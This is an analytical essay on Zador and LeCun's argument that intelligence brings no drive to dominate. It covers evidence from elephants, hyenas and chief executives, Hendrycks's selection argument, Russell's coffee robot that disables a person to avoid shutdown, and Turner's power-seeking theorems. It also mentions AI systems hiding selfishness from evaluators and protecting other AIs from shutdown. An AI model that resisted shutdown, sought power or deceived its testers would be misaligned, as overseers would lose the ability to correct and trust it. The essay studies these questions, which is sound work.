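# Zador and LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator" and the claim that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

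## What the essay argues

*Don't Fear the Terminator* is a short opinion essay about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might take over the world, published on Scientific American's Observations blog on 26 September 2019. Its authors are Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without wanting to rule anybody. In their view, people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, because evolution gave humans both and the two therefore look inseparable.

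Zador and LeCun want to dispel a story familiar from films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Zador and LeCun think science fiction has come to treat it almost as a law that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over people. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer that it wouldn't.

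Zador and LeCun's reply depends on defining intelligence as the ability "to acquire and apply knowledge and skills" in order to reach a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. A chess program's final goal is to win, and guarding its queen is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only as long as it helps the program win. On Zador and LeCun's definition, intelligence helps an agent reach its final goal, but no amount of it determines what that goal will be.

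Zador and LeCun compare intelligence with horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly. All of these are adaptations, traits that spread because they helped animals survive and breed, and an animal can put them to many uses. A ram can fight its rivals with its horns, but the horns do not make it want to fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that people overlook this about intelligence because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was a way to rise in the group and so leave more offspring.

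Zador and LeCun write for a general audience and do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to a goal and never the goal itself.
2. The survival instinct and the drive to dominate come from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection.
4. So AI systems will have such drives only if people put them in.
5. People have no reason to put them in.
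6. So an accidental takeover by AI is very unlikely.

"Don't Fear the Terminator" states parts of this argument almost word for word: that intelligence provides only the means to reach goals, that AI did not go through natural selection, and that people are unlikely to end up "unwittingly" under the thumbs of digital masters. The word "unwittingly" limits the conclusion, which does not cover people who deliberately build a domineering machine or send an obedient one out to conquer.

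"Don't Fear the Terminator" only partly explains where the drives come from. Zador and LeCun trace the goals of survival and reproduction to natural selection, which wired them into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. They are less definite about the drive to dominate. In the subtitle, the survival instinct leads to an impulse to dominate, while the body of the essay ties dominance-seeking to testosterone, with elephants and orangutans as examples. The survival instinct alone cannot produce the drive, because the simplest organisms have that instinct, on this account, but have no rivals to dominate.

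Zador and LeCun leave unstated the step from the premise that AI did not evolve to the conclusion that AI has no such drives unless people install them. They make the weaker claim that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Something that lacks one cause of a trait can still acquire the trait another way, as a child born with no fear of dogs may develop one after being bitten. The step therefore needs the further assumption that natural selection is the only source of these drives apart from deliberate design.

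Much of the later dispute is about that assumption. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich cite the essay as the optimists' case and divide the replies to it into two groups. Some critics grant that AI did not evolve but still expect it to protect itself and seek power, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Others argue that AI is subject to natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI meets the conditions for natural selection because systems vary, some do better than others in a competitive market, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Boudry and Friederich do not find this argument compelling as it stands, since people steer the process, but they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

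Zador and LeCun write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and follow this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. This is a claim about what designers can do. They do not write that nobody would build in a drive to dominate. In later statements, LeCun made the claim about what designers will do.

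### Three meanings of "dominance"

The argument has another gap just before its conclusion. Even if no AI system ever has a drive to dominate, a takeover is unlikely only if takeovers require such a drive, and whether they do depends on what "dominance" means.

A drive to dominate can mean a drive for rank. In this strict sense, an animal or machine wants to outrank or control others as a final goal, meaning as an end in itself.

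Dominance can also mean power that someone seeks as a means to another goal. Power here is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals are. A charity director who wants a bigger budget and more staff so that the charity can vaccinate more children is seeking power, and may not care about status.

Lastly, an agent can end up in control without seeking it. Boudry and Friederich use "dominant" in this sense when they describe humans, who together with their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals and whose decisions determine the fate of many wild species. They attribute this dominance to intelligence, especially the intelligence that people pool in groups. They also recall what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, which is that the future of gorillas now depends entirely on humans, their close relatives. Humans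 gained this control even though few of them have ever wanted to rank above gorillas.

Zador and LeCun's argument concerns the drive for rank and the survival instinct they see as its basis. The argument is sound, at least conceptually, because the ability to solve problems does not imply a wish to outrank others.

"Don't Fear the Terminator" discusses power as a means when it describes the films, where HAL kills to stay in operation and the imagined machine seeks dominion to survive. Zador and LeCun answer that an AI without a survival instinct has no reason to fight for survival. This works if survival can only be a final goal. But if staying in operation also helps with a different goal, such as winning at chess or running a power station, a machine has a reason to stay in operation even without the instinct. The comparison with horns fails for the same reason. Zador and LeCun define intelligence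 as skill in finding means, and that skill, unlike horns, might lead a machine to work out that control over others would be useful. Critics raised this objection under LeCun's Facebook post about the essay.

"Don't Fear the Terminator" opens with the fear that machines will replace humans as the dominant form of life, and it ends by promising that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command". That conclusion is about who ends up in control, but the premises are about whether machines would want to dominate. The premises support the conclusion only if machines could not end up in control without a drive to dominate, and the case of the gorillas suggests that they could.

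### The risks that Zador and LeCun accept

Zador and LeCun complain that the story of an AI takeover draws attention away from likelier harms. People will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, they write, and new modes of warfare may follow. They cite a prediction that AI may eventually displace 47 per cent of jobs in the United States. They expect new jobs too, but say that workers will have to retrain for them and that some will be left behind. Without new fiscal policies, they add, the gaps in wealth and income may widen. They also mention failures in life-critical applications. Their worst case is a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots, which would be the fault of the humans commanding them.

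The list ends with "unknown unknowns", the risks of a new technology that nobody anticipates. Zador and LeCun rank these as more concerning than an inadvertent takeover, but they do not explain why an inadvertent takeover could not be one of them.

### Earlier and later versions

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument before Zador and LeCun, in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), an extract of which Popular Science printed as *We're told to fear robots*, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He argues that people fear subjugation by AI because they confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In his view, human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because our brains are products of natural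 selection, which is a competitive process. People who imagine AI dystopias project this "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself.

Pinker then addresses a worry that Zador and LeCun do not, that a machine might do great harm while single-mindedly pursuing a goal people gave it. For example, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. Preventing this by making a system's goals match what people want is called value alignment. Pinker calls these disaster stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He says that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and understand what a speaker means. This is in tension with his own distinction between intelligence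 and goals, because if goals are external to intelligence, a machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and have no reason to act on it.

LeCun has restated the dominance claim several times since 2019, but he has changed its biological explanation. The essay explains the drive to dominate as a product of the survival instinct. In a 2023 post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun instead argued that humans evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and so some people have a drive to dominate and others have much less of one. This explanation fits the simplest organisms better, since a solitary creature can struggle to survive with nobody to outrank. LeCun was also certain that AI will one day surpass humans in every domain, and predicted that it would stay subservient because people would design it that way, like a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the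 boss's job.

In October 2023, LeCun gave the Financial Times an example that Business Insider repeated in *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). He said that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, scientists such as Albert Einstein would have ended up rich and powerful, but they were neither. The example conflates wanting power with getting it. Einstein's lack of power is equally consistent with his never having sought it and with his having sought it and failed. The example is decent evidence that intelligence alone does not win power among humans, but much weaker evidence about whether intelligent people want power.

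By February 2026, LeCun had openly stated the premises that the essay left to its readers. He had left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and was executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs. At a conference in Gurugram, India, the journalist Shoma Chaudhury asked him whether a future superintelligence might come to dominate the world. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he replied that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said, and added that of course "we won't do that". LeCun was claiming that only designers could give machines this desire and that they won't, but as ThePrint reports it, he offered no separate argument for either claim.

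LeCun has not softened his position since 2019. Forlini (2026) reported it on 1 October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Eleven days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, but for other reasons. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean-language report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, quotes him as saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly. The 2019 argument does not depend on these claims about ability and pace, because it allows for machines that outthink people and denies only that they would want to rule. It could therefore still hold even if LeCun badly underrates current systems.

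In a later interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador called alignment "in some sense, the most fundamental" of the AI problems that neuroscience might help with. By alignment he means chiefly balancing many objectives at once, as an animal balances hunger against the danger of a predator. People have a reason to give machines some concern for survival, since nobody wants a robot that wanders into a lava pit, but Zador noted that this concern can be weak. An ant would rather not die, other things being equal, but readily sacrifices itself for its colony.

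He developed the theme in a chapter of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, and there Asimov's laws return in a different role. Zador supposes that an engineer tries to build all three into a single objective, the quantity that a system learns to optimise:

L = β₁ Law₁ + β₂ Law₂ + β₃ Law₃

L is the total loss, which training reduces, and each β is the weight on one law. Zador writes that practical experience suggests it would be very hard to find weights that satisfy all three laws in the right circumstances, and that one law would overwhelm the others. He now calls the laws appealing "if naive". He also retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. The AI concludes that it would do better without humans, because they might switch it off. Zador considers the story deliberately absurd, but he thinks it shows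 that a narrow goal can do harm when a system cannot weigh it against others. He regards such weighing as a basic ability of every animal and one of the hardest things for present AI. Pinker had counted this ability as part of intelligence.

Zador's remedy is an "evolutionary curriculum", in which AI systems would learn in stages that follow the history of animal life, from simple movement through contests between predator and prey to cooperation and tool use. Engineers would train them with ordinary machine learning methods rather than random mutation. In 2019 Zador and LeCun found it reassuring that AI had never been through evolution, but five years later Zador proposed putting it through an imitation of evolution to make it safer. If competition among animals produced the drive to dominate, a curriculum that includes such competition might produce it again. Zador expects the social stages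 to have the opposite effect, by giving AI systems enough in common with humans for people to domesticate them, as they once did with dogs.

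## Whether dominance comes from evolution and not from intelligence

Zador and LeCun support their claim with examples from elephants, orangutans and ambitious humans. If intelligence brought a drive to dominate, equally intelligent animals should care similarly about rank, and more intelligent people should be more domineering. Field biologists, economists and psychologists have collected evidence on both predictions.

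### Elephants and orangutans

The Scientific American essay says female Asian elephants live in "tightly cooperative groups" without clear dominance hierarchies or matriarchs. The best evidence on their hierarchies comes from de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer's *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (2016), which compared females at Uda Walawe National Park in Sri Lanka with female African savannah elephants at two reserves in Kenya.

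The Sri Lankan team could recognize 286 adult and near-adult female elephants individually and observed them on 805 days between 2007 and 2012. They recorded an encounter when one female pushed or chased another, drove her from water or laid a trunk across her neck, or when one backed away or waited her turn. They saw 75 such encounters. Observers in Kenya recorded 264 in 206 days, even though they counted only aggression.

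To test whether the females had a ranking, de Silva and colleagues looked at them in threes. In a ranked group, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Without a ranking, C is as likely to beat A as to lose. The researchers compared the real results with 10,000 simulated sets in which a coin toss settled every encounter. The African females' results were far more orderly than the simulated ones (P < 0.001), even after the researchers cut the Kenyan data to 75 encounters to make the comparison fair. The Asian females' results were not (P = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least as unusual about 64 per cent of the time).

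Dominance still partly followed age. In Sri Lanka the older female won 56 per cent of encounters and the younger won 19 per cent; the rest were between females of similar age. In Kenya the figures were 59 and 8 per cent. Zador and LeCun's statement that there is no *clear* hierarchy is therefore fair. Chelliah, a researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), cautioned that elephants may settle rank through scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and her colleagues doubt that there is a strong hidden hierarchy, because the females meet so rarely.

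"Tightly cooperative" is less accurate. Members of a clan usually spread out over several groups that can change within hours, according to *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*. At Uda Walawe, females from different social units mostly ignored or avoided one another, which seems to be largely how they prevent conflict.

The study did not measure intelligence, but the two elephant species are close relatives with similar bodies and diets. If they are about equally clever, cleverness cannot explain why one has firm ranks and the other does not. De Silva and her colleagues attribute the difference to habitat. Uda Walawe, in Sri Lanka, gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year and the Kenyan site about 350. Where water and fresh forage are scarce and predators threaten calves, elephants gain from staying together and following an experienced elder, so they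 repeatedly meet the same rivals. At the wetter Sri Lankan site, a female who doesn't want to be subordinate can leave.

This helps Zador and LeCun's argument, since it suggests that intelligence does not determine how hierarchical an animal is. But the Sri Lankan females may still have a drive to dominate, because the researchers observed how the elephants related to each other, not what motivated them. The researchers also warn that forcing elephants into habitat that is already full could lead to crowding and competition. Female elephants may compete for rank when it benefits them, rather than from an instinct that operates regardless of circumstances.

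Orangutans are a weaker example. Zador and LeCun note that orangutans live largely alone, that females do not seek dominance and that males occasionally fight over females. But an animal that is usually alone has few chances to outrank others, whatever its motives. When ripe fruit draws several female orangutans to one large fig tree, they sometimes displace one another.

### Testosterone

Zador and LeCun conclude from these animals that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". Comparing the sexes within a species is a sensible way to test this, because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* explains that males compete for mates and advertise themselves through musth, a recurring condition that begins with a surge of androgens, the hormones that include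 testosterone. Ratings of 15 behaviours in semi-captive elephants, reported in *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females*, are also consistent with the claim. But male and female elephants differ in size, how they live and what they gain by fighting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of testosterone.

Female spotted hyenas outrank the males that join their clan, even though adult females usually have less testosterone in their blood than those males. A young hyena generally takes a rank just below its mother's, in large part because relatives back it in disputes. Hormones may still contribute, since female hyenas are exposed to high levels of androgens in the womb, but an adult's testosterone level does not reliably predict its rank. In people, too, testosterone predicts aggression only weakly.

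Zador and LeCun claim only a correlation, and the elephants are consistent with one. But we can infer little about machines from it, because a hormone can strengthen or weaken a motive without being the only thing that could produce it. A computer's lack of testosterone therefore doesn't settle what it will want.

### Clever people and powerful people

Zador and LeCun add that even among humans, those who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us". The Swedish military used to test almost every young man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the scores of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent.

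Adams and colleagues found that 17 per cent of chief executives of large Swedish companies came from the top 4 per cent of the population in cognitive ability. Most of these executives were therefore not among the smartest, but very clever people are rare in any occupation because there are few of them. They were still more than four times as common among these executives as in the population.

Other studies of leaders have found similar results. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that Swedish municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter than the population they represented. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled studies of intelligence and leadership in 2004 and found a correlation of .17 between leaders' intelligence test scores and how effective others thought they were, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect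 one. The British Psychological Society, describing later work by John Antonakis and his team, reports that greater intelligence helps leaders on balance, but perhaps not at the highest levels of intelligence.

All of this evidence concerns who gets power and who is thought to use it well, whereas Zador and LeCun were writing about who seeks it. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the smartest people don't want to be chief executives, because of the pressure and uncertainty. Military test scores cannot confirm this guess about motives.

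Personality research bears more directly on the motive to dominate. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined 159 samples with 418,630 people in all and found a correlation of .09 between cognitive ability and dominance, or .11 after statistical correction. A correlation of .11 means that differences in cognitive ability account for about 1 per cent of the differences in dominance. Personality tests mostly measure a readiness to take charge, which is milder than a wish to rule. Even so, this finding supports the essay's main biological claim better than anything in the essay does.

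The biological evidence therefore separates the drive to dominate from intelligence fairly well. But it cannot show that the drive needs evolution, because the elephants, hyenas and chief executives in these comparisons all evolved by natural selection, and there is no unevolved animal to compare them with.

### From animals to machines

The essay's subtitle extends the argument from animals to machines by saying that AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct". Unless natural selection is the only possible source of such an instinct, this is denying the antecedent, the fallacy of concluding "not Q" from "if P, then Q" and "not P". Natural selection gave birds the ability to fly, but aircraft can fly without having gone through it.

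Natural selection also produced animal intelligence, so the same reasoning would prove that machines cannot be intelligent, which Zador and LeCun don't believe.

Zador and LeCun have a reasonable answer, however. Aircraft fly because engineers worked hard to make them fly, and AI systems have become intelligent because researchers worked hard to make them intelligent. Nobody is working to give them a lust for power. We can't prove that a pocket calculator will never become jealous, but we don't worry about it because we know of nothing that would make it jealous. By this argument, anyone who expects a machine to have a drive to dominate should explain where that drive would come from.

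That is a fair demand, but it means the argument holds only until someone identifies another good candidate for the source of a drive to dominate. Apart from the possibility that machines would seek power as a means to other goals, critics have proposed two candidates, competition among AI systems and the human writing from which many of them learn.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rejects the premise that natural selection does not apply to AI. He thinks AI meets the three conditions for natural selection set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. New AI systems resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data.

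None of this requires genes. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = (Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an individual has the trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term, the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes between an individual and its successors, such as mutations in animals or a developer's edits in software. The equation applies to kindness as well as cruelty, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think the covariance will be positive for bad traits.

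Hendrycks's reason is competition. Suppose that one company tells its AI agent "don't break the law" and a rival tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, and occasionally one of them will give the rival an advantage. If the rival prospers, others copy its agent, and over many rounds of copying, agents become less scrupulous. Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly, since developers or the systems themselves can change software far faster than animals can breed. The process doesn't require anyone to intend to build a ruthless machine, so it challenges Zador and LeCun's assumption that such drives must come from a designer.

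Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke does this without any wish to dominate ants. So even if Hendrycks is right, machines could push people aside without the motive that Zador and LeCun say they will lack. Zador and LeCun would then be right about the motive but wrong to find its absence reassuring.

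Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They point out that dog breeding does too, yet most dogs are friendly. Breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing, which makes the covariance between aggression and number of offspring in the Price equation negative. Boudry and Friederich attribute selfishness to blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. AI systems are closer to domestic animals, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication can still produce dangerous animals, such as fighting dogs. An army could likewise select AI systems for being lethal, but it would not want weapons that attacked their owners.

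Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not undo this. Their example is aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has still become much safer, because passengers and regulators insist on safety. I would not rely much on that example if a system can hide the trait in question.

Unlike passengers in a crash, customers may not notice that an AI system only looks trustworthy. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread.

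Boudry and Friederich discuss an extreme version of this problem, in which a system understands how people are judging it and hides its selfishness to survive selection. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how the selfishness arose. That is correct, but it offers no protection if selfishness arises in some other way.

They also see limits to the danger they concede to Hendrycks, that AI systems could "go feral" and reproduce unsupervised. Not every loss of human control would lead to blind selection, since an AI system that redesigned itself would be choosing with foresight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is much more worried about this. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he urged companies not to let AI systems they cannot trust design the next generation, and said the companies were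 on track to make that "crazy, dangerous bet".

### Drives learned from human text

In a popular summary of Boudry and Friederich's paper, Boudry concedes that even thousands of years of domestication have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, sheep and pigs, which still resist slaughter. Breeders began with wild animals that already had the instinct. Computers have no wild ancestors, so AI developers might seem to have an easier job.

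Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people who fear death, many of whom also care about status. According to the summary Wiblin published with the interview, Bengio thinks that learning to imitate people can make models absorb human-like drives, including behaviour that resembles self-preservation and a tendency to protect other AI systems from being shut down. If he is right, natural selection has influenced these models indirectly, by shaping the people who wrote the text they learned from. Zador and LeCun's premise that AI did not evolve would still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to expect AI to lack evolved drives.

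Bengio's examples are about survival, and inferring a drive for rank from them takes a further step. Zador and LeCun can hardly object to that step, since in their own subtitle they trace the impulse to dominate to the survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun could object that imitating a motive is different from having it. A novelist can write a convincing tyrant without wanting to rule, and a model that predicts what ambitious people write may only need to represent ambition. Human writing is also full of kindness, obedience and self-sacrifice, so it is unclear why a model should pick up the worst of it. This is a good reply as long as the model only writes. The novelist doesn't act on the tyrant's motives, but once people let a model send messages, spend money and run programs, an imitated motive may guide its actions just as a real one would.

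Another reply is that developers can train unwanted drives out. Boudry mentions chatbots that tried to entice journalists to leave their spouses, and says companies rush to remove such behaviour. The example supports him on the power of selection, but it is awkward for Zador and LeCun because presumably no designer intended this behaviour. It came with the training, and the company had to remove it afterwards. Bengio regards this kind of patching as a game of cat and mouse, which gets harder as models learn to recognise when someone is testing them.

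Bengio's own proposal, called Scientist AI, would use mostly the same text but label most of it as things that somebody said. Developers would train the model to judge what is probably true and to explain why people say what they say. Such a model could learn all about ambition without being trained to sound ambitious. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, plans to test the idea by training small models from scratch and comparing them with ordinary ones of the same size. If it works, Zador and LeCun will have been right that intelligence can come without human drives, but developers will have had to change how they train models to achieve this.

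## Whether a machine would seek power without wanting it

When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook in September 2019, Russell, Bengio and Zador joined him in the comments. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces what they wrote. A commenter named Elliot Olds put the main objection to LeCun, arguing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't trade while off, and would seek power, because power would help it make money.

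This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining power, help achieve almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom did so in 2012.

### The coffee robot

Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

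The observation is easy to check. Russell was describing a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of states, actions, chances and rewards, used to find the course of action that scores best. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If the robot sets off straight away, there is a chance p = 0.01 that the person switches it off before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button removes that chance and does not reduce the reward.

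Not pressing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Pressing: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot does better by pressing whenever p is above 0. So a machine can have a reason to overpower somebody without any drive to dominate.

But Russell chose conditions in which the robot's objective gives no weight to the person's welfare, and pressing the button carries no penalty and always works. The model therefore proves that such a case is possible, but not how common it would be. LeCun accepted the calculation but denied that it mattered, because he said only "unbelievably stupid" engineers would build a superintelligent machine without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise or rule out harmful behaviour. Besides this claim about engineers, he and Zador made several claims about the robot.

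### Retaliation and rare solutions

Zador questioned whether disabling the human is the best solution. He wrote that killing people is risky unless the robot is all-powerful, because they will retaliate and might also build protector robots to stop other robots from killing. In the model, let q be the chance that pressing the button fails and the robot never delivers the coffee, and let p be the chance that it never delivers the coffee if it doesn't press. Pressing scores 1 − q and not pressing scores 1 − p, so pressing is better only when q is below p. If p is 0.01, the robot should press the button only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of success.

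So Zador is right about weak robots, but his reply holds only while people can defeat the machine. It gets weaker as machines become more capable, because q, the chance that pressing fails, goes down. It also gets weaker as people become more willing to switch the robot off, because p goes up. If p were 0.5, the robot would gain by pressing even with a 40 per cent chance of failure.

Zador also argued that killing is only a tiny share of the ways an all-powerful robot could protect itself. It could, for example, put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice.

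Zador's comparison with pairs of numbers that add up to 4 leaves out the scoring. All such pairs are equally correct, but an MDP ranks plans, so the best plan can be rare. A good chess player with thirty legal moves will find the only one that gives checkmate. Zador's better point is that the force field also scores 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer killing. Russell answered that he and others are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. In the model, every plan that scores 1 stops the person from switching the robot off, and the plans differ only in how violently they do it.

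### Weak instrumental goals

LeCun wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, its interest in self-preservation disappears and people can turn it off. That is true of a robot that fetches one cup, although by then it may already have pressed the button. Many jobs don't end after one task. Suppose the robot fetches a cup every day for a year, and each day has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off for good before it delivers. On average, it will deliver about 96 cups if it leaves people alone and 365 if it presses the button on the first morning.

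These figures also help to test LeCun's claim that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He is right in the case of a single cup, where the button is worth only a hundredth of a cup and a small penalty for harming people would outweigh it. Over the year, however, the button is worth more than 200 cups. An instrumental goal is as strong as the difference it makes to the final goal. This difference can be large, as it is with money, which people spend forty years working for without being born wanting it.

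LeCun's evidence was that orangutans don't dominate one another. But solitary animals would gain little from dominance, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict that they would seek it.

People's treatment of ants is a better comparison. People poison ants because the ants are in the kitchen, and they do it effectively, even though hardly anybody has an instinct to do it or enjoys it, and nobody does it to gain status over them. The comparison only partly supports fearing machines, since people rarely bother with ants that stay outdoors, and some would rather carry an ant outside than kill it. How much harm an agent does in pursuing its goals depends on what gets in its way and on what else it cares about.

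### Whether understanding the request is enough

*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), a blog post written a month after the debate, tries to improve on LeCun's defence by distinguishing two machines that Russell's example treats as one. The first is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, and fetching coffee is one of its built-in routines. It might scald someone by accident, but it can't plot against anyone. The second is a general servant that can carry out requests nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, it must work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that freezing the coffee to avoid spills or downloading a picture of a cup would not do. The post suggests that a machine that gets all of this right would probably also work out that the request doesn't permit killing anyone. It may therefore be hard to build general intelligence without some safeguards emerging as a by-product.

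Later language models give this idea some support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Borrowing an example from Russell, he then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

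But understanding what people mean does not guarantee acting on it, and the same objection applies to Pinker's similar argument. One commenter on the post imagined a servant built to satisfy as many requests as possible. It would fetch coffee, but it would also breed creatures that made endless easy requests. The chatbot's answer shows that it can recognise the limits of a request, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when breaking those limits helped it finish a task. *Fetch The Coffee!* does show that Russell's model, in which the robot cares about nothing but coffee, may be a poor guide to machines that learn what people want from what people say.

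### How many goals favour power

Russell chose the goal in his example, but Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was already trying to prove something about goals in general when the debate began. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues cite Zador and LeCun's essay among works that attribute such worries to treating machines as if they were human. Their published 2021 version proves that in many environments, the best policy for most goals is to keep options open and avoid being shut down.

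They treat a goal as a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number, and a policy as a rule for choosing an action in each state. The power of a state s is how well an agent that starts there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the best policy collects from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because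 the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so a robot that cares about the long run should avoid it in the other four. With 99 places to go instead of two, being switched off would be best in only 1 per cent of orders. The theorems extend this to environments where one action leads to a copy of every long-run option that another action leads to, and perhaps to others as well. At least as many shuffles then favour the first action as favour the second.

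The video game Pac-Man illustrates the result. A player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state for ever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues use a counterexample to show that their result is not true by definition. In one small environment with random rewards, going north gives the agent more power (3/4) than going north-east (2/3), but north-east is the best move for two thirds of reward functions because going north is a detour. They also say that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems assume an optimal policy and an agent that can observe the whole state of its world, and real systems rarely meet either assumption.

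Looking back, Turner found the Facebook debate very confused. He thought the two sides should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek it, given their beliefs about the environment and the machine's likely objective, rather than whether a robot "would" press a button. But he granted that Zador and LeCun had one good point, that people choose the objective. Designers don't draw a reward function at random, so we can't infer from a theorem about most reward functions what theirs will favour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to find objectives that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

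### What reward does to a system

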